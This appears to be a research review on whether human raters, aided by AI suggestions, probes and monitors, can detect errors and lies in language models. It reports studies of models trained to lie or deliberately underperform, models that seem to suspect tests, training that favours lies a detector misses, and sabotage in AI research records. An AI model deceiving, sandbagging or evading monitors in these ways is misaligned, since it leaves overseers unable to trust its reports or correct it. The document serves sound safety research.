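Raters usually see the model's answer before they start checking it, and may look for reasons to believe it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers, on which GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time. They knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time" and could discuss each question with it. Half first had to read GPT-4's arguments for both answers.

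The two opposing arguments made people more accurate where GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Opposing arguments had a similar effect in Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment but made no clear difference anywhere in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

In the second experiment, people read long answers by GPT-4 and researched them online, some with guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even in wrong ones. Access to evidence is therefore not always enough for people to catch errors. In a long answer, a person can confirm several true claims and miss the false one. Jain and colleagues' raters had an easier task, because they checked one sentence at a time and the fact-checker had already selected relevant quotations.

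Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could talk to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. This strategy can outperform both the person and the model without anyone detecting a mistake in the model's reasoning, but the advantage shrinks as models acquire the knowledge people have.

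### Fewer corrections with newer models

The largest recent test, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), used two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. It covered 3,957 questions from eight collections, including factual questions, logic puzzles and judgments about the safety of AI agents. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. They recruited 416 raters and, for each question, used the most common answer among three of them.

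Some raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification but without Sonnet's confidence. Others worked with Gemini, which divided the question into subtasks, filled in the answers that it gave high confidence and left the rest to the rater.

The table shows how many disagreements per 100 questions people got right and how many the model got right. As in the earlier formula for a judge and a detector, people are more accurate than the model only if the first number is larger. The figures for aided raters are calculated from the accuracies that Shi and colleagues report, and all figures are rounded.

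| Model and help | People right, model wrong | People wrong, model right | People's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no help | 12.7 | 15.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Sonnet, possible answers | 7.1 | 10.7 | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Gemini, no help | 13.2 | 14.2 | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini, subtasks | 8.0 | 6.9 | 64.5% | 63.4% |

With either kind of help, people corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors. Unaided raters were right on 36.7 percent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while raters who saw its suggestions were right on only 20.6 percent. The aided raters' overall accuracy hardly differed, because they also made fewer mistakes where Sonnet was right. The average therefore hides a serious loss for anyone using human ratings as an independent check on a model.

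Raters working with Gemini were slightly more accurate than both unaided raters and Gemini alone. On the questions that Shi and colleagues reserved for testing, the aided raters beat Gemini by 1.6 points, a statistically significant difference. They would have scored below Gemini without one set of questions about different cultures, on which Gemini often marked several answers as true when only one was. On factual questions that call for a web search, the aided raters scored 12.5 points lower than Gemini.

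The comparison has two weaknesses. Shi and colleagues collected the aided and unaided ratings in separate studies, with no record of random assignment between them, so the groups may have differed. The assistants also had no access to web search, while the models had it when they answered factual questions on their own. Raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions on those questions were 26 points less accurate than unaided raters, possibly because they accepted poorly informed suggestions instead of looking for the answers.

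Rules for choosing between the human and the machine answer did not recover the lost corrections. Someone who always picked the right answer when either Sonnet or the unaided raters had it would have been right on 78.0 percent of the questions. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. Even the rule that turned out to work best for each combination did on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources throughout.

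AI help did not always lead raters to report more problems. In one task, raters decided whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. They correctly refused 89.7 percent of the unsafe plans described in detail when unaided, 81.2 percent with Sonnet's suggestions, and 84.9 percent with Gemini's subtasks. Aided raters also refused fewer safe plans. In similar tasks, Sonnet had often accepted unsafe instructions that people refused, so raters who followed it would refuse less often. As with human lies, whether assistance produces more accusations or fewer thus depends on how readily the assistant makes them.

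### Deciding whether an AI is deceptive

One of Shi and colleagues' collections, Liar's Bench, does concern dishonesty. Raters read a conversation and decide whether the AI's final message is deceptive. On the 371 messages in the test set, unaided raters were right 46.9 percent of the time, Sonnet 46.6 percent and Gemini 42.6 percent, all slightly worse than a coin toss. Raters' accuracy fell to 42.0 percent with Sonnet's suggestions and was 48.0 percent with Gemini's subtasks. Accuracy may have been so low across the board because the text of a message often doesn't show whether it conflicts with the information the model had.

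However, people and models made different kinds of errors. Some of the messages were reports by an AI trader that had received insider tips. Sonnet wrongly labelled 31 honest reports deceptive that unaided raters had judged correctly, while the raters wrongly labelled only two that Sonnet had judged correctly. Sonnet also identified four deceptive reports that the raters missed. As with human lies, people were less likely than the machine to call something deceptive. Believing these reports was usually right, but this does not prove that raters could recognise honesty, since somebody who believed every report would also have judged all 31 correctly.

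Assistance could replace this leniency with a false accusation. In one report, the AI trader told its manager about an insider's tip but added that it had "not acted directly" on it. All three unaided raters called the report honest, which matched the official label. Three other raters saw Sonnet's arguments for both verdicts, and all three called the report deceptive, though they were less confident on average. Shi and colleagues picked this example because all the verdicts changed with assistance, so it is not typical. The label is also debatable, because the trader had bought the shares.

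The opposite happened in a conversation where an assistant answered as if the user were male and then said it had no information about the user's gender. Three unaided raters called the second message deceptive. Sonnet's main suggestion was that the message was truthful, and two of the three raters who saw the suggestion agreed. It was based on reading the message as a factual claim and left out the conflict with the assistant's previous answer that made the message dishonest.

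Dividing a conversation into subtasks can hide such conflicts too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini split conversations by subject, for example into questions about gardening, and none of the subtasks covered whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Subtasks did not improve accuracy on any of the three deception collections. Shi and colleagues therefore had Gemini explain how each subtask related to the purpose of the check. On transcripts of agents that might be secretly carrying out a harmful task, raters with these subtasks were right 72 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for unaided raters. Gemini alone also scored 72 percent, so the raters may have just adopted its answers.

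In all of these tests, the raters and their assistants had only the text of a conversation or a record of an agent's actions. Some newer detectors also use the model's internal activity, which may contain signs of deception missing from the text.

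## Lie detectors for AI models as aids to human evaluators

Besides the text of a conversation, developers can examine a model's internal calculations and, for many models, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Researchers have built lie detectors from both sources. Whether such a detector would help a human rater depends on how accurate it is and on whether people would use it the way they use detectors of human lies.

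### Training a probe

A language model turns each word or word fragment of a text into a long list of numbers, and each of its layers changes that list. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls these intermediate numbers activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses activations as its features, much as older text detectors use word counts. Running a probe takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the activations, as *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out.

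The most thorough recent comparison of detectors comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained one of their probes as follows:

1. They took pairs of instructions, one calling for honesty and one for deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) lists typical pairs, such as "You are an honest AI assistant" and "You are a deceptive AI assistant".
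2. They combined the instructions with factual sentences, leaving off the last five words of each sentence.
3. They ran the model on these texts and recorded the activations of one layer at the last five word fragments.
4. They fitted a classifier that separates the activations under honest instructions from those under deceptive ones.
5. They ran the probe on ordinary answers and set the threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of them.

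In the simplest case, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's values, like the linear detector for hotel reviews. One way to choose the weights is to subtract the average activation under honest instructions from the average under deceptive ones. A high score means the activation resembles those of a model told to deceive. The probe scores each word fragment of a new answer and averages the scores. However, it may learn to recognise the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself, and so miss lies that a model tells for other reasons.

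Cooney and colleagues also designed a probe that classifies the model's activation where it answers yes or no to the question "did you lie in the last message?" The training examples include models that lied and confessed as well as models that lied and denied it, so the answer alone does not reveal whether the model lied. An older method is to ask the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and classify the probabilities of its answers.

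The simplest detector to understand is a *reasoning monitor*, a second language model that reads the written reasoning and answer of the model being tested. Cooney and colleagues had GPT-5.5 Pro rate from 0 to 10 how confident it was that a model was lying, and counted a score of 8 or more as an accusation.

### Good on lies to order, poor on trained lies

The first test used trivia questions that each model had answered correctly under neutral instructions. The model then answered them again under instructions that either asked for honesty or induced lying, for example through pressure or role play. For the second test, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately give a hidden fault. One kind treated the user as a woman, for instance by choosing feminine forms in a French translation, but denied having any information about the user's gender.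 Another deliberately did badly on maths questions in English and denied doing so.

The table gives median results for the same underlying models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers recognised as honest, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lies on instruction | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, lies on instruction | AUC, trained lies |
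|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on paired instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies (first row), the probe's AUC of 0.75 equals that of Kleinberg and Verschuere's detector of false weekly plans, yet its verdicts are barely better than guesses. The probe still tends to score lies above honest answers, but its threshold, which came from ordinary text, is in the wrong place. A rater would therefore learn almost nothing from its "lie" or "no lie" verdicts alone, but could learn something from its scores for many answers.

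To find out why accuracy fell, Cooney and colleagues gave untrained models written instructions to conceal the user's gender in the same way. The "did you lie?" probe did well on these models (0.85), so training probably caused its decline on the trained models. The other two detectors were close to chance even on the untrained models, which suggests they fail on this sort of lie however it arises.

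The reasoning monitor reached 0.82 on the trained lies, but the test favoured it. Cooney and colleagues had discarded the organisms' responses whose written reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief, so the remaining responses tended to contain the evidence the monitor needed. Newer models may write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

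Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models, but only when the models had been instructed to lie. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that the internal states of AI agents can be used to predict, well before the decisive step, whether they will behave honestly or deceptively, so a detector could warn a supervisor in advance.

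However, headline figures in this field can change substantially when they are rechecked. Cooney and colleagues re-examined a well-known 2025 probe that reportedly caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers while flagging 1 percent of honest ones. After they corrected an error in how the code set the threshold, the probe caught 73.2 percent of the deceptive answers.

They distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be useful as one tool among several, even if it partly detects general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95 percent probability that the model does not think it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far out of reach. A detector that fulfils only the weak hope might be enough for a rater, since the earlier experiments show that mediocre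 advice can help a judge who would otherwise guess.

### Turning activations into words

A probe gives a rater a number without reasons, but other tools describe activations in sentences. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) found that these oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on tests of finding hidden faults in models. A rater could ask an oracle whether the model is concealing something and would get a fluent reply.

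An oracle's fluent reply can still be wrong or incomplete. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles that fail to report particular concepts even when the activation contains information about them. An oracle's failure to report deception is therefore weak evidence that the model is honest. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), language models without special training usually overstate their confidence when they express it in writing. One remedy is to ask the oracle the same question several times and keep an answer only if most of the replies agree.

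Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this restriction by training two models together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the copy, the higher the reward, so descriptions that leave out important information score badly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as

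variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the copy) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

A perfect copy scores 1, and the systems reach 0.6 to 0.8. This measure does not test whether a description is true, and some descriptions contain false details. For example, a description of a text about a royal dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

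One of their cases shows how people can sensibly use such descriptions as leads to check, as fact-checkers did with quotations. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, so the researchers searched the training data and found English translations of questions paired with untranslated foreign answers.

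Labels on internal features need similar checks. Some tools split a model's activations into thousands of components, which another program names. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *The Secret Agenda* that components with names related to deception were rarely active when models lied to win a game. They call their results preliminary, but a rater who trusted those names would have missed most of the lies.

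### What the tools add for an investigator

A tool that reads a model's activations has to be compared with questioning the model more thoroughly. *AuditBench* (2026) made this comparison using an AI agent to search models for hidden behaviours. The best tools that only converse with the model beat every tool that uses its activations. Activation tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent in one group of models and made little difference in another.

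*Pando* (2026) controls for what a model reveals about itself. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the model explained its decisions faithfully, asking it questions worked at least as well as any tool for examining its internals. Otherwise, those tools helped only if they identified the features the decision depended on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a better result for their descriptions, which helped AI agents find the root cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour more often than other tools did.

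An AI agent used the tools in all of these tests, so the results may not apply to people. An agent can read thousands of noisy descriptions and look for repetition, which a human rater with a few minutes per conversation cannot do.

Companies already use such detectors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system whose layers are, in order, activation probes, a model that reviews behaviour, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text now inform monitors in regular use at Anthropic, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong commentary, quotes a similar judgment from OpenAI, which regards a model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring chiefly as a way to see more of what models do. The UK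 AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that researchers poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work.

### When a model counts as lying

Few people would dispute the labels in the experiments on weekend plans, but it is often unclear whether a model has lied, even to someone with the full record.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They distinguish this from simpler kinds, such as a stick insect misleading predators with its body or an opossum playing dead by instinct. A poker player deceives strategically, bluffing because of what the opponent will think.

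Developers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. Such a model is probably like an opossum playing dead, because it may have learned a reflex without representing what Alice will believe. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the circumstances, for example by making it clear that Alice already knows the answer, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

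Role play is another difficulty. Many test sets have the model play a deceptive character, and it may be following an instruction within a fiction without trying to mislead anybody. The human writers also lied on instruction, but being told to pretend did not change their own plans for the weekend. Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can apparently change what a model treats as true, so an answer that contradicts the model's answers elsewhere may be honest in its context.

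One way around these problems, used by Cooney and colleagues, is to ignore intent and define a lie as a statement that the model itself takes to be false. This definition still requires evidence of what the model believes. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One earlier organism had been trained to treat the user as a woman, but when tested with new questions it assumed a male user 23 percent of the time. Their own organisms applied the trained belief about gender in 60 to 78 percent of new situations, depending on the underlying model. This is better evidence of belief, though a model can answer some of the test questions correctly without using the belief.

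Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of test sets in which the model's beliefs have been verified. Proving that a model believes the opposite of its answer is itself a form of lie detection, so these test sets can contain only lies that some method can already expose. Detectors may do worse on lies that no method exposes.

Agreement between humans and a detector cannot replace true labels. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), an AI monitor flagged 89 percent of the responses that most human annotators had called deceptive, and about 11 percent of those they had not. The comparison excludes responses the annotators found unclear, where a rater would most want help. According to the paper, this agreement does not measure accuracy, since nobody has true labels for these responses.

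The dispute over what counts as a lie creates a problem for aided raters that people judging statements about weekend plans did not have. A rater who thinks role play is harmless will reject a probe's flag on a model playing a liar, even though the flag may be correct under the probe's definition. An experimenter would record this as under-reliance, when the rater and the probe are only using different definitions of a lie. The definitions of over-reliance and discrimination apply to models only once the rater, the detector and the experimenter use the same one.

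### Rare lies and an unknown base rate

Judges in the earlier experiments usually faced equal numbers of lies and truths, and some of them knew it. A person rating a deployed model does not know how common lies are. If they are rare, most of the answers flagged as lies will be honest, as with the border checks and staff vetting discussed earlier. The corrected 2025 probe was about 73 times as likely to flag a lie as an honest answer, but if one answer in 1,000 were a lie, only about 7 percent of the answers it flagged would be lies. Balanced accuracy does not reflect this because it gives lies and honest answers equal weight however rare the lies are.

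One might hope to estimate the base rate from the detector's own flags. With D for the lie detection rate and F for the false accusation rate,

base rate = (share of answers flagged − F) / (D − F).

This works badly for rare events. Suppose the true base rate is 0.1 percent, and the operator believes F is 1 percent when it is really 1.2 percent. The formula then gives 0.38 percent, almost four times the true rate. Cooney and colleagues set F using ordinary answers, and it could easily differ by more than 0.2 percentage points in conversations about medicine or computer security.

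A layered system changes the base rate a person sees. If each layer passes on only what it flags, and a second reviewer flags lies at ten times the rate it flags honest answers, the share of lies would rise from 0.1 percent to 7 percent after the probe and to about 42 percent after the reviewer. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic. A person reviewing the remaining cases would judge a mix of lies and honest answers similar to that in the laboratory experiments, so those experiments may be a better guide to the last layer than to the first. But every case would reach the person already flagged as a lie. The person would need to know how often such flags are right, and could not learn from these cases alone how many lies the detectors had missed.

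### Accusing a model instead of a person

A rater who calls a model's answer dishonest doesn't risk a friendship or reduce anyone's pay. If people reject accusations mainly out of consideration for the accused, they should accept a detector's verdict that a model is lying more readily than the same verdict about a person.

The evidence on human lies suggests that this effect would be small, since judges were almost as lenient when an accusation cost the writer nothing as when it cost the writer money. Averaging can also make raters resist confident accusations, even when accusing has no social consequences, and it would do so for raters who start out believing a model. Shi and colleagues' unaided raters were lenient even towards an AI trader, which had nothing to lose.

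Raters may also be quick to accuse a model of lying, rather than reluctant. Developers may pay them to find faults, so that making an accusation looks diligent and missing a lie looks careless. Programmers who worked with CriticGPT reported more problems than those who worked alone, including more that did not exist. A rater who has read about deceptive AI may also start out suspicious, and averaging that suspicion with the detector's verdicts would make the rater resist verdicts of honesty.

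False accusations against models also take up experts' time, which is why Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, expect developers to prefer detectors that rarely flag honest answers, even though these miss more lies. If the ratings are used in training, a false accusation penalises an honest answer. Both problems affect the developer and the users. Whether raters take them into account probably depends on what they are told and paid for. An experimenter could measure the social effect directly by showing two groups of judges the same statements and verdicts, and telling one group that the statements came from a person and the other that they came from an AI model.

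### When the verdicts feed back into training

When evaluators' ratings are used to train a model, a lie detector that guides those ratings also influences the lies it will later have to detect. In experiments with human liars, calling one person a liar doesn't change how the next person lies.

Cundy and Gleave simulated human evaluators aided by a lie detector. They generated about 65,000 questions, each with background information, one truthful answer and one that contradicted the background. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant either reports or denies that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. They trained a probe to detect lies using 5 percent of the data, which they assumed experts had labelled correctly. Simulated cheap labellers then compared the remaining answers with the probe's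 help, valuing an undetected lie at 2 points, a truthful answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1. Cundy and Gleave note that giving raters a "deception alarm" amounts to the same procedure.

They then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on these preferences. In one method, the model generated several answers to each question and learned from their scores, while in the other it learned only from the fixed pairs of answers.

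| Training method | Probe's lie detection rate | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers | 95% | 8% |
| Own answers | 57% | 93% |
| Fixed pairs | 82% | 15% |

When the model was trained on its own answers, the outcome changed abruptly at a lie detection rate of roughly 70 to 75 percent. Below that rate, more than 85 percent of answers were lies, and the probe missed nearly all of them. Training on fixed pairs kept lies below 25 percent at realistic detection rates. A stronger penalty for departing from an honest starting model also reduced lying, bringing it close to zero when the probe caught about 70 percent of lies. The small percentages are approximate because GPT-4o counted the lies, and its labels matched human labels 91 percent of the time.

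The points explain why a mediocre detector is so dangerous here. If D is the lie detection rate and a model lies without regard to the detector, its average score is

2 × (1 − D) − 1 × D = 2 − 3D.

Honesty always scores 1, so lying at random scores higher only if the detection rate, D, is below one third. At a detection rate of 57 percent, it would score 0.29. The model lied in 93 percent of its answers anyway, so training must have favoured the particular lies that the probe missed. A detector's average accuracy before training cannot show how many such lies exist.

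The simulated labellers acted on every flag, unlike any judges described so far, but real raters would dismiss some. If they treated a lie as undetected whenever they dismissed its flag, they would have to accept more than about a third of correct flags for training to favour the truth over flagged lies. This is because undetected lies beat the truth in 73 percent of the simulated comparisons, while detected lies seldom did. When Von Schenk and colleagues' judges were shown a "lie" verdict they had not asked for, they accused the writer 40 percent of the time. If raters were equally reluctant to accept flags, the detector would have little influence on training.

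The experiment used one small model and one artificial dataset, and Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether the results hold for much larger models. They recommend using detectors that catch more than 90 percent of relevant lies, and checking whether the model has adapted with a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling. On present evidence, that detection rate is hard to reach, since none of Cooney and colleagues' detectors came close to 90 percent on trained lies.

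### Models that suspect a test

Raters most need to know how accurate a detector is, and that accuracy is measured in tests. The result applies to ordinary use only if models behave the same way in both settings, and models can sometimes recognise a test. The Decoder, a news site, reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research saw signs of this in a joint study of training against covert scheming, and so doubted how reliable the apparent improvement from the training was.

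A model may also internally represent the suspicion that it is being tested without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions of this unspoken suspicion in Claude's activations more often during tests than in real use, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. They cannot confirm any single case, because nobody can observe the model's belief directly, but the pattern is what one would expect if the descriptions were roughly right.

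If a model suspects that it is being tested, a detector's measured accuracy could be too high or too low. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test will rarely lie unprompted, so researchers must rely on lies they have instructed or trained it to tell, which may be easier to detect. A probe may also learn to recognise signs of an artificial situation, if these are more common in the deceptive examples than in the honest ones. It would then do well in tests but flag the wrong conversations in real use.

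Human writers in deception experiments also know that they are in an experiment, so the stated accuracy of detectors of human lies has the same weakness. Kleinberg and Verschuere's participants even knew that a computer program would assess them. People follow a detector more closely when they read that it is accurate, so a figure from unrealistic tests could lead raters to trust a detector of model lies far more than they should.

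### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have measured how accurately human evaluators judge a model's honesty with and without the verdict of a probe or reasoning monitor. In the closest experiments, raters judged possibly deceptive conversations with the help of suggestions or subtasks from a language model. The assisting models had only the text and were often no better than chance.

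*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested how well people with AI help could find deliberate sabotage in records of AI research. This task is related to lie detection, but sabotage need not involve a false statement. The human auditors received an audit by Claude Opus 4.8. Across 104 human audits, their AUC was 0.588, compared with 0.743 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.731 for Claude Fable 5.1, both working alone. The auditors identified 21.9 percent of the methods of sabotage, counting partial answers as half, while Fable 5.1 identified 37.1 percent. These figures compare aided people with AI models, so they do not measure how much the AI audit helped.

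A direct experiment would assign raters at random to groups that judge the same conversations with different help.

| What the rater sees besides the conversation | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline for the assistance gain |
| Detector's verdict and its tested accuracy | Effect of the verdict |
| Extracts from the model's reasoning, or descriptions of its activations | Effect of evidence without a verdict |
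| Verdict and the same evidence | Whether the verdict crowds out the rater's own reading |
| Verdict on request, with some requests refused at random | Who asks, and what the verdict does to them |

The experimenter would also score the detector alone on every conversation, to test for complementarity. The main measures for each group would be the lie detection rate, the false accusation rate, and how often raters switch to the detector's verdict when it contradicts their own, counted separately for correct and incorrect verdicts. To measure switching, some raters in the groups that see a verdict should judge each conversation before seeing it. Others should see the verdict from the start, in case committing to an opinion changes how raters use it.

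The conversations need labels that meet the objections of Smith and colleagues. Two sources are Cooney and colleagues' organisms and the transcripts behind *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. In some of these transcripts, a supposed tutor had secret instructions to get a real user to click a suspicious link or run obscure code. The hidden goal is certain in these cases, though a sceptic could still call it role play. The set should also include honest mistakes, because otherwise a rater who called every false answer a lie would look like a good judge of lies.

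Half the raters should see equal numbers of lies and honest answers, and the other half should see a set in which perhaps one answer in twenty is a lie. Detecting a rise in the lie detection rate from 50 to 60 percent, with the usual 80 percent chance of success, takes about 390 judgments of lies in each group. Getting that many when one answer in twenty is a lie takes nearly 8,000 judgments per group, and more if the same raters and conversations recur. Experimenters could avoid most of this work by measuring the lie detection rate on the balanced set and using the other set mainly to see whether raters become less willing to call an answer a lie when lies are rare.
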